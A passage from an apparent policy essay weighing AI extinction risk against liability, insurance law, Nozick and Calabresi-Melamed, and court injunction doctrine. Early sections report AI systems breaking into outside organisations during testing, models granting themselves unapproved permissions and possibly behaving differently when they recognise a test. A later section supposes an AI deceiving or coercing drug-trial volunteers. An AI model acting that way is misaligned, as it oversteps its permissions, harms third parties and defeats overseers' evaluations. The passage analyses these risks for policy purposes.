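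Courts regularly award money for deaths, even though death is irreversible. They can do so because relatives survive to receive it and the society around them still works. A disaster that killed a million people would leave both conditions in place in most of the world.

### What the 2026 incidents show

There is no past case of extinction by AI, so the evidence that it could happen is indirect. Some of it comes from 2026, when four developers disclosed that their systems had entered outside organisations without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. On July 30, Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had entered three organisations. Meta's Muse model entered another company's systems, an incident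 KTVU dates to August 5. On September 18, and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, Google disclosed that Gemini had entered three companies in May.

These cases show that developers can't reliably keep their systems inside a test. Four companies had the same kind of failure within months, so carelessness at one of them can't be the whole explanation. In its prospectus, Anthropic also says that models have been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given", a passage Hunton quotes. Google's intrusions came out only after four months and a reporter's questions, so there may be others still undisclosed.

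The incidents can be interpreted in less alarming ways. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its model internet access while a contractor was testing it. Google's model was taking a test of its hacking ability, and attacking the wrong target during a hacking exercise is less strange than starting an attack during ordinary work.

The damage was small enough that any of these companies could easily have paid for it, so the incidents are not examples of uncompensable harm. They might count as near misses, which Weil would use to set punitive damages, and some developers paused training afterwards. But they don't show that an AI system could keep control of anything once people tried to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point more generally: weak oversight and excessive autonomy could cause severe harm, but someone who predicts a permanent outcome also has to explain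 how they would lead to it despite safeguards and chances to recover.

In a later incident, AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce said that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. If the agents had done serious damage, the victims would have had the same trouble proving in court whose agents they were.

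### Cyber and biological capability

The break-ins are also direct evidence of cyber capability, since the systems got into real networks, not just simulated ones. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Amodei's September warning that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Amodei has access to unreleased models, but his forecast goes far beyond anything the incidents have demonstrated.

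Evidence about biological weapons is more limited. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. But its disclosure doesn't show how many attempts the company missed or how much the models would have helped. Even with good instructions, a person may lack the materials and laboratory skill to make a weapon.

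Good results on safety tests offer only limited reassurance, because the tests may understate what the models can do. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, Anthropic acknowledges that a model might realise it is being evaluated and change its behaviour, and that a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release.

Developers may also have less time to find such problems. Anthropic hired METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. This is some evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but not that the acceleration is unstoppable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians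 obsolete?* (2026) finds that results from systems that can propose and test changes to themselves don't by themselves show self-sustaining growth in general intelligence.

### Expert estimates of the risk

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers its latest survey, from December 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to an audience at Harvard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts a different question in May and June 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, gave to the BBC. *Will AI kill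 us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports the estimates of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | The same | 10% |
| Harvard audience, before the event (median) | The same, with the word "unimpeded" added to the question | About 50% |
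| Expert panel, 2026 (median) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (median) | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% |
| Irving | Extinction, with no date given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences between the questions. Williams assumed that nobody would intervene. The expert panel was asked about a disaster that most of humanity would survive, and the researchers about one that might leave everyone alive but powerless. Other well-known estimates are vaguer and don't necessarily refer to extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25%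 chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, and Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of a catastrophic result.

The results also depend on who answered. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and its median was ten times that of the researchers in 2023. The latest AI Impacts survey has a milder form of this problem. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and nobody knows whether the worried were more likely to answer. Staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers are also almost two years old, so they can't reflect the incidents of 2026.

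Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked when every occupation could be automated, which is close in meaning, the date was 56 years later, in 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years in earlier results, and warns that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

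Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts' question about extinction, arguing that its wording promotes the idea. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question, and that in 2023 the median for each was 5% or 10%. Every respondent also answered a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. This is a good answer to the charge that one odd phrase produced the result, but all the versions mention extinction or something like it. Researchers also have no record of successful predictions on the subject. Hinton, whose estimate is in the table, said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

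Surveys show that many researchers, not only a few activists, are concerned about extinction. In the latest survey, about half put the chance at 10% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. These estimates are too unreliable for a calculation based on any one of them to be trusted to within a factor of ten.

### Are the extreme scenarios too speculative?

Tom's Hardware reports that Donald Trump has called these fears "a hoax" and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called them a "distraction". Huang added that if the labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", so even he accepts that a serious enough failure of control would justify stopping. The critics in Scientific American's article think that speculation about the future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. They may be right, but that doesn't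 affect whether extinction is possible.

A stronger objection is that extinction would require a long chain of events, which a frightening story can make seem much likelier than it is. An AI system would have to become dangerous, escape control, resist attempts to stop it and then do something humanity couldn't recover from. If each step had a 30% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be only 0.8%.

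But there may be more than one route. Ten independent routes at 0.8% each would give a combined chance of about 8%. Some routes might also be short. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a single action could start a process that continues without further AI involvement. A system that helped someone release a sufficiently deadly virus would not need to resist shutdown afterwards. As sceptics point out, these sums depend entirely on invented probabilities, and so does a sceptic's estimate of 0.8%.

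Some forecasters on the expert panel expect a smaller disaster to come first and prompt governments to act. This has happened with other technologies. But the warning would have to come early enough, and both optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. The break-ins of 2026 were warnings of a kind. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

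Sceptics also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the fear inside the companies is "not a marketing stunt". He gave up a job at a company about to list its shares, which suggests he meant it. He could still be wrong, and other researchers are less gloomy. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. About 30% thought it highly plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 49% expected AI's long-term effect to be good and 29% expected it to be bad. The sample is small, so the poll is weak evidence for either side.

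The absence of a precedent is weak evidence that the danger is low, because people can only look back on a history in which they have not gone extinct, however high the danger was. For the same reason, people could not use any historical record to show that an estimate was far too high. The evidence supports the claim that permanent harm is possible, but it is consistent with probabilities from well under 1% to more than half.

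### Signs of a misclassified harm

The most common mistake is to call a loss uncompensable because insurers won't cover it. A simple check is to total the loss and look for anyone who could pay it. In the shared vendor example, insurers might refuse to cover a $50 billion loss that Anthropic could pay from its cash. A government backstop can also cover what insurers won't, and Trout notes that the US has provided one for terrorism and for nuclear accidents.

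Insurers can also start covering losses they once excluded. They excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies before a separate cyber insurance market developed, and National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* predicts that AI insurance will follow the same path. Anthropic's warning that insurers may lack "capacity or expertise" mixes up two problems. If insurers lack only expertise, which they can acquire, they are able to pay for the loss but don't yet know what to charge for covering it.

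Broad survey categories cause similar confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks over the next five years. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average was 21.5%. But the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused either more than $100 billion in financial losses or more than a million deaths. At the official value of a life, a million deaths amount to 142 times the financial threshold, while Anthropic could pay $100 billion with less than half its cash. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts expect very large losses, but poor evidence of how likely losses too large to pay are. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds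 for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Fifty deaths come to $710 million at the official value per life, which a large developer could pay hundreds of times over. The 62% is weak support for a halt because it mostly covers disasters that liability could handle. If AI progress is rapid, the panel puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5%, and such a catastrophe is much closer to the scale of harm that would justify a halt.

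Treating human extinction as a very large bill is a mistake because nobody would be left to receive the money, even if a developer had it. At $14.2 million each, the lives of about 8.2 billion people come to roughly $116 quadrillion. A regulator could use that number to decide how much to spend on prevention.

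## Whether a harm that cannot be compensated may be prohibited

Someone can agree that no developer could pay for a catastrophe and still deny that a government may stop the developer from risking one. Drivers with minimal insurance might kill people whose families they could never repay, yet the law lets them drive. An advocate of a halt therefore has to explain when inability to pay for a harm is a reason to prohibit risking it, and why that reason applies to AI if it doesn't apply to cars.

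### Paying afterwards or asking first

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways a state can protect an entitlement, such as a right to breathe clean air. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without the holder's consent if they pay a value that a court or another public body sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it even to a willing buyer. All three can apply to one house. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, the government can take the house for an official price, and the owner may not sell it while drunk.

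Accident law mostly works as a liability rule. A developer whose model injures a bystander may owe compensation, but it did not need the bystander's permission to create the danger. That freedom makes sense if the developer can pay compensation, but a developer that can't pay still benefits from the rule without being able to meet its condition.

The natural alternative is a property rule, under which the developer would need consent first. TOTM's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a blog post about the article, gives the usual advice to use property rules when the harm is hard to value in advance and negotiation is easy, and liability rules when the value is clearer and negotiation is difficult. AI catastrophe fits neither case, because nobody can reliably value the harm and the developer would have to negotiate with about 8.2 billion people.

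If a property rule protected each person's right not to be endangered by AI, any one person could refuse to sell that right. Calabresi and Melamed observe that when deals are very expensive to make, giving people an entitlement has nearly the same effect as forbidding them to sell it. The right would therefore amount to a ban that nobody had voted for. In practice, a legislature would have to consent or refuse on the public's behalf. That is much less than individual consent, and the US Congress has no authority to accept a risk for people in India or Brazil.

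### Nozick on prohibiting risk

The philosopher Robert Nozick wanted a state that did little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud, so his work is a useful test of whether someone hostile to regulation could support a halt. In the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks why a state should forbid people from violating others' rights if they fully compensate their victims.

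One of Nozick's answers is that people would fear having their arms broken even if they knew they would be compensated. Another is that full compensation only returns victims to where they started, so the violator keeps the entire gain from an exchange the two should have negotiated. He also points out that if no payment could make up for an injury, permitting it on condition of payment already amounts to prohibiting it.

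That settles the matter for acts that are certain to cause an injury that cannot be compensated, but AI development only risks one. Nozick found risk much harder to judge. Many ordinary actions slightly increase the danger to others, and a society that forbade everyone to take risks they couldn't cover would not be very free. Yet he also couldn't see how to justify letting people impose risks on others they couldn't compensate.

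Nozick's solution was to allow some prohibitions but make the people who benefit compensate those they disadvantage. Suppose a state forbids a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure. He may never have hurt anyone, and in most places life without a car is hard. Nozick thinks the people whose safety improves owe him something for this disadvantage, such as the extra cost of taking taxis. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer they stop from using an unusually dangerous process, because almost nobody needs to do these things to live a normal life.

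A frontier developer looks most like the manufacturer. Only a few companies train the most capable models. A halt could cost Anthropic's shareholders much of the company's $1.3 trillion market value, but Nozick's principle covers disadvantages in ordinary life, not lost profits. Users would lose little at first if existing products stayed on sale, as the nonprofits suing in San Francisco propose. Researchers would lose jobs, though most could find other work in software. People with diseases that AI might have helped cure have the most serious complaint, but the state would not be forbidding them to do anything, so the principle as Nozick states it doesn't obviously cover them.

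The developer could reply that it is only writing software, which millions of people do. Nozick saw that almost any act can be made to sound ordinary in this way. Russian roulette, he noted, is a dangerous way of having fun, and the manufacturer's process is a dangerous way of earning a living. He had no general rule for choosing the right description. A government that wanted to respect his principle could pay displaced researchers for a time and leave investors with their losses.

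### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, tries to justify stopping developers on libertarian grounds. He starts with a factory that spreads lead dust over its neighbours' land, where most libertarians would agree that the owner should pay for the damage. If the damage could exceed everything the owner has, the owner should carry insurance. Otherwise the owner keeps the profits from taking the risk while the neighbours bear the losses, which Soares regards as a form of theft.

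Soares then applies this to companies that put everyone's life at risk. An ordinary policy would be useless, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for human extinction and could sell the cover for almost nothing. He therefore says the developer should pay people in advance for exposing them to the danger, which he calls "apocalypse insurance". If the developer can't afford the price, it has to stop.

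In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Soares wants developers to buy the right to endanger people. This would be a property rule if each person could refuse the offer, or a liability rule with payment before the harm if a public body set the price.

By a rough calculation, a developer could afford to compensate people for only a very small risk of extinction. If the official US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, applied to everyone in the world, a 1% chance of extinction would cost $142,000 per person, or about $1.2 quadrillion in total. Anthropic's $230 billion in cash comes to $28 per person, enough to pay for a risk of about one in 500,000. If it instead handed out shares worth its entire market value, each person would get about $159, enough for a risk of one in 90,000. The US figure is too high for people in poor countries, who would accept less because they have less, but people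 generally demand disproportionately more as a risk of death gets larger.

Soares concedes that no existing institution could run such a scheme. He wants governments to enforce a worldwide shutdown, and he uses the insurance idea to show that people who believe in free markets can support one. Many of the replies to him are about the price.

The most interesting objection is that a developer could pay with a share of the gains. A company that expects superintelligent AI to create almost unlimited wealth, and had planned to keep 10% of it, could offer to keep only 9%. On paper, the 1% it gave up would be worth far more than any insurance premium. But the offer would only be a promise about a future that may never arrive, and the danger would be as great as before. However, if a regulator refused to count such promises, the scheme might block a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone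 and a 99% chance of making everyone's life enormously better.

A share of future gains can have value even if it pays nothing after a catastrophe, just as people buy lottery tickets that pay nothing if they lose. The trouble is that a company that controlled a superintelligent system might be able to ignore a court order to hand over 91% of the proceeds. The offer would be more credible if people received shares now, with votes and a legal claim on current profits. It would still need their consent, and some people wouldn't accept a sizeable risk of death for any sum.

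Other critics ask who would set the probability, since there is no record of past losses to consult. Whoever set it could make almost any activity unaffordable. Critics also worry that officials could call anything they disliked an external cost. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard allowed people to use force only against direct and immediate threats, because he feared that vague future dangers would excuse every kind of tyranny. By that standard, AI development is not yet an act of aggression.

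Self-defence also supports this conclusion. If a man stacks dynamite against his neighbour's wall and starts laying a fuse, the neighbour doesn't have to wait for the explosion before stopping him, whatever the man says about his intentions. The same could be true of someone who builds a nuclear reactor in his garage for purely scientific reasons. This argument doesn't depend on the price of the harm, but it does require enough evidence for a reasonable observer to conclude that the danger is serious, and people agree much less about the danger of AI than about the danger of dynamite.

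Robin Hanson proposes using liability for smaller accidents to discourage a runaway AI, which would improve the promise to pay. Soares denies that a promise to pay afterwards could ever be enough.

### Cars, colliders and cures

If an advocate of a halt argued that nobody may expose others, without their agreement, to harm that nobody could compensate, the same principle would prohibit driving, because a dead pedestrian can't receive any money. Johnson notes that under American common law the victim's estate gets no damages for the death itself, and that families can recover their own losses only because statutes allow it. Aircraft also expose the people beneath them to a tiny risk of death, and airlines pay those people nothing for bearing that risk.

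George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) offers a good reply. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, and each gets the same freedom in return. A company that imposes a much greater risk than it receives can't justify that risk in the same way. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians who never drive, though they still benefit from driving when they buy food delivered by lorry. AI developers can also say that the public will benefit from their work, but the exchange is much less equal because very few people could impose a comparable danger on the developers.

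The risk from AI is also larger than the risk from cars, at least on the more pessimistic estimates. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one resident in 8,500. Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is equivalent to about 1% a year, nearly 90 times as high. But if that difference is what separates AI from cars, the case for prohibition rests largely on the probability of harm, whereas the principle based it on inability to pay.

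A second complaint is that the principle would have blocked other technologies. The Large Hadron Collider is an extreme example, because critics feared the particle accelerator would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth, a loss nobody could have compensated. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. Nuclear power is a more practical example. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US Congress limited what plant operators would owe after an accident, knowingly permitting an activity that might leave victims partly unpaid.

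An advocate of a halt can accept some of these comparisons. From 2014 to 2017, the US government suspended funding for certain experiments that made viruses more dangerous, and many people think it was right to. Nuclear power had a legislature's explicit approval, and even a terrible reactor accident would leave a functioning country to help the victims. The 2008 defense of the collider relied partly on the survival of white dwarfs, a type of dense star that should have been destroyed if such black holes were dangerous. AI developers have no natural experiment of this kind. These distinctions are sensible, but again most of them concern evidence and political approval rather than anyone's ability to pay.

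The third objection, that halting AI could also lead to deaths, is harder to answer. Around 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent just one death in a hundred, delaying it by a year would mean 600,000 more deaths. Valued at $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $8.5 trillion, which is more than the US government spends in a year. Nobody would compensate those people or their families either. Applied evenly, the principle might therefore forbid both developing AI and stopping it.

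One reply is that a developer who stops merely fails to help the sick, whereas a developer who causes a catastrophe kills people. But a government that imposes a halt prevents a willing company from helping willing patients, much as it would by banning a useful drug. A better reply is that society can correct a mistaken halt. If a pause turns out to be unnecessary, voters can end it and most of the benefits will come later, while nobody can reverse an extinction. Governments could also exempt narrow medical systems. This reply favours a pause over a ban, but it doesn't help people who die during the pause, and it doesn't remove the need to compare the two dangers.

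### Would a probability threshold help?

One could limit the principle to risks above a certain probability. That would exempt aircraft and perhaps the collider while keeping the idea that some risks are unacceptable at any price. Nozick doubted that anyone who believes in natural rights could find a principled place to draw the line. If stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, it's hard to explain why imposing a one-in-a-million chance of killing him doesn't.

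A threshold can be useful even if its exact position is arbitrary, as with speed limits. But plausible thresholds lead to different conclusions about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI before 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about one in 20,000 a year, less than half the risk of dying on American roads. A threshold that permits driving would also permit AI development on that estimate, but not on Hinton's.

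Physicists have suggested a much stricter standard for risks to the whole planet. According to Johnson, the scientists who assessed an earlier American collider regarded a one-in-5,000 chance of destroying the Earth as "comfortable". He thinks most people outside physics would find this far too high for an experiment. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 19 times higher than one in 5,000. Anyone who applies the physicists' limit for a single project to the AI industry can object to AI development without deciding whether the sceptics or the pessimists are right.

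This standard is stricter because extinction kills everyone together. A one-in-8,500 chance of death is the same risk to a person whether or not everyone else would die too. Theories that consider only each individual's right not to be endangered therefore struggle to explain why a shared catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths. An advocate of a halt has to add another reason, such as the loss of all future generations or the fact that nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

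A threshold applied to each training run separately can also permit too much risk in total. If a regulator permitted any run with less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a hundred runs at 0.05% each would all qualify, and together they would carry a risk of nearly 5%. The regulator would have to set one limit on the whole industry's risk over some period and divide it among the developers.

With those repairs, a threshold answers the objections about cars and colliders reasonably well. It doesn't answer the objection about cures, because a limit on risk doesn't account for what people would gain by exceeding it. Developers may usually act first and compensate people for harm later, but a developer that couldn't pay loses that permission. That is a good reason to require it to get public approval, but whether the public should refuse depends on how likely the disaster is and what people would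 lose by stopping.

### What a judge would ask

Courts already treat inadequate compensation as a reason for prohibition, though seldom a sufficient one. A plaintiff who wants a permanent injunction has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right. New York Appellate Digest's *A Permanent Injunction Is Not Appropriate* describes a case in which an appeals court reversed a trial judge's injunction because the plaintiffs had alleged only economic losses. Extinction would easily meet the requirement of irreparable harm.

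Federal judges must also compare the hardship to each side and consider the public interest under the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*. For a preliminary injunction, the court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* requires the plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The judges in the coal mine case from the 1940s required less of the plaintiff, refusing to gamble with human life "at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also have stopped the railway they were protecting, because running trains also puts lives at risk.

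If money is an adequate remedy, a court can let a defendant pay and carry on. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, a cement plant near Albany sent dirt, smoke and vibrations onto its neighbours' land. The trial court put the permanent damage at $185,000, while the company had invested more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. New York courts had previously stopped any nuisance that caused substantial damage, whatever the cost to the polluter. They had even stopped a pulp mill worth over a million dollars from polluting one farmer's stream. Bergan (1970) wrote for the majority that following this rule would close the cement plant at once. The court instead ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid for all past and future damage.

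In effect, the court replaced a property rule with a liability rule. Judge Jasen dissented, accusing the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong". He would have given the company 18 months to control its dust or stop producing it. Once the company had paid, he argued, it would have no reason to reduce the dust. Bergan replied that better equipment depended on research by the cement industry worldwide, which one company couldn't speed up. If nobody had found a solution after 18 months, he added, a judge would be unlikely to close just this one plant.

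An AI developer couldn't use the majority's remedy against a danger of extinction, because no sum would be adequate and nobody would be left to receive it. But other parts of Bergan's reasoning would help the developer. He thought courts were badly equipped to make policy on air pollution as a by-product of a private lawsuit, and a judge could say the same about AI. Research on controlling advanced AI also depends on the whole field, so Bergan's objection to Jasen's deadline would apply here too. Plaintiffs who fear a future catastrophe also cannot prove damage that has already happened, as the neighbours in Albany did.

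### Why the collider suits failed

The collider's opponents never got to argue about remedies. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because CERN, the international laboratory that built the collider, has immunity there by treaty. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued American agencies that had helped fund the project, seeking an environmental impact statement. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, Gillmor (2008) granted the government's motion to dismiss. According to Johnson, Gillmor treated the scientific dispute with respect, but found that American involvement was too small to give her jurisdiction and suggested that the plaintiffs take their concerns to the political process.

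Wagner appealed and lost again, in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). To have standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, he needed to show an injury that the defendant had caused and that the court could remedy. The judges held that he had shown only "potential adverse consequences", and that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. Even if it were, the collider was controlled by CERN, not the American government, and Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. The ruling is not a binding precedent, and the judges did not assess the physics.

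Other plaintiffs who fear a low-probability harm face the same difficulty. Mank (2010) reads the Supreme Court's decision in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* as rejecting standing based on a statistical chance of harm. He would prefer to ask whether the plaintiff faces a "realistic threat". He expected the decision to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, because judges there had been more generous to some plaintiffs.

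Johnson considers what a judge should do if such a case ever clears these hurdles. Courts rarely forbid conduct merely because it is careless. A careless driver may hurt nobody, and regulators or the police usually deal with dangerous behaviour before anyone needs an injunction. But a New Jersey court recognised that it could protect a telephone company worker from her colleagues' tobacco smoke, and judges routinely issue restraining orders against violent partners under statutes that don't require a previous injury. In 1892, by contrast, a New York judge declined to stop blasting that had already damaged a neighbour's property, because a general rule against it would have ended public building works. He invited the plaintiff to return with stronger evidence.

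The hardest problem is scientific. A judge can't check the physics, and nearly every expert has either a career or a life at stake. Johnson also thinks cost-benefit arithmetic is useless here, because small changes to the guesses reverse the answer. He suggests that judges examine how far they can trust the people who say the project is safe. He would ask four questions:

- Is the theory behind the safety claim new or changing quickly?
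- Could the scientists have made an error in their data or calculations?
- Does the organisation's culture discourage doubt?
- Do the people who assessed the danger stand to gain from the project?

CERN did badly on several of these. In 1999 physicists argued that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole, and two years later theorists showed that CERN's new one might. Defenders then said that any black hole would evaporate, until a leading physicist questioned that theory in 2004. The argument about white dwarfs followed in 2008, and everyone who wrote the main safety papers on black holes had ties to CERN. Johnson still thought disaster very unlikely. He worried that if courts refused to hear such cases, scientists alone would judge the dangers they created, and that if courts granted every request, objectors could stop any project too complicated for a court to understand.

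### A suit against an AI developer

AI companies lack the defences that protected CERN. No treaty gives them immunity, they do business in California, and the nonprofits have sued the developers themselves, so an order would bind the people who train the models. CERN also insisted that its machine posed "no conceivable danger", whereas the plaintiffs can quote Anthropic's warning to investors and Amodei's 10–25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which Anthropic would have to explain. These statements make the fear harder to dismiss as fantasy, though they don't prove that a disaster is likely.

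The nonprofits chose California's Unfair Competition Law, under which private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. A group that fears human extinction therefore has to show some small loss it has already suffered. The state's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that staff time an organisation spends opposing an unlawful practice can count as a loss. If a federal court hears the case, the plaintiffs will also have to meet the standing rules under which Wagner's case failed. State governments that enforce their own consumer laws usually don't have to show a loss of their own.

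A plaintiff is more likely to win an injunction against conduct that is already illegal. Johnson says an injunction would have been easy to get if a collider had violated a binding safety standard, but no such standard existed. The break-ins of 2026 may bring AI plaintiffs closer to showing such a violation, because entering another company's network without permission can break existing law. A judge could respond by forbidding developers to run hacking tests on systems with internet access, which would address the proven violation without stopping research. To freeze all development, the judge would have to accept that making models more capable is itself the dangerous act.

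Johnson's questions would help plaintiffs attack a developer's safety claims. The methods behind those claims are new, models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and the staff who judge the danger often own shares. Anthropic could point to METR's review, which is more outside scrutiny than CERN arranged for its black hole assessments. A judge could order the companies to produce internal messages and could question the researchers who wrote them. But a judge can doubt a developer's assurances and still not know how likely a catastrophe is, and under *Winter* a federal judge needs some basis for calling it likely.

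By suing five companies together, the nonprofits avoid one weakness of the Albany case, which targeted a single plant in a large industry. But the court still could not reach developers in China and elsewhere. A judge who shares Bergan's caution would probably see that as a reason to leave a general freeze to legislators and, at most, order the companies to fix the failures that have already occurred.

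## Repairing liability and insurance instead of halting

Instead of halting AI development, legislators can change who pays for its accidents, how much they pay and when. Some proposals would make more money available to victims after a disaster. Others would charge developers for the risk of a disaster before it happens, which matters most if lawsuits would be impossible after the worst accident.

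### What present law offers

Weil tells Filan that US courts could impose strict liability for frontier AI without a new statute. They could extend the existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities without departing far from precedent, although he expects them to hesitate to put any software in the same category as dynamite. He has less hope for product liability, which covers only what a company sells and so wouldn't apply to a model that a developer built for its own use. A plaintiff who alleges a bad design also usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to build a safe system.

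Strict liability would let more victims win, because they would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. But it would not give the developer any more money to pay them.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites workplace accidents as evidence that such a change can save lives. In the 1910s, American laws made employers pay for injuries without proof of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery might have become safer in those years anyway, so the laws may explain only part of the fall.

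The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave consumers worse off. Many victims already have health insurance. If developers also had to insure against the same injuries, customers would pay for that cover again through higher prices. This is a good argument against strict liability for every minor AI error, but it is weaker when the harm is catastrophic, because health insurers, like liability insurers, would struggle with a million claims at once.

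The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link. The directive also drops a rule that let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defects.

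However, it compensates individuals, not businesses that lose money. Unless a country opts out, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI developer could often make that argument, since Anthropic warns that a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped more victims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

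American lawmakers have also moved away from liability. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that focused on liability, then signed a 2025 bill that focuses on transparency. Schwarcz and Wolff point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the new law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Victims can still sue for damages. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools if the developers publish details of how their models work.

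### Charging for disasters that didn't happen

Weil wants juries to award damages for the disaster a developer risked as well as the injury it caused. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a dangerous new drug can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Their losses may be modest, but a system that would do this might have done something far worse, and its developer could not have been sure that it wouldn't.

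In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the punitive damages *S* for one plaintiff are:

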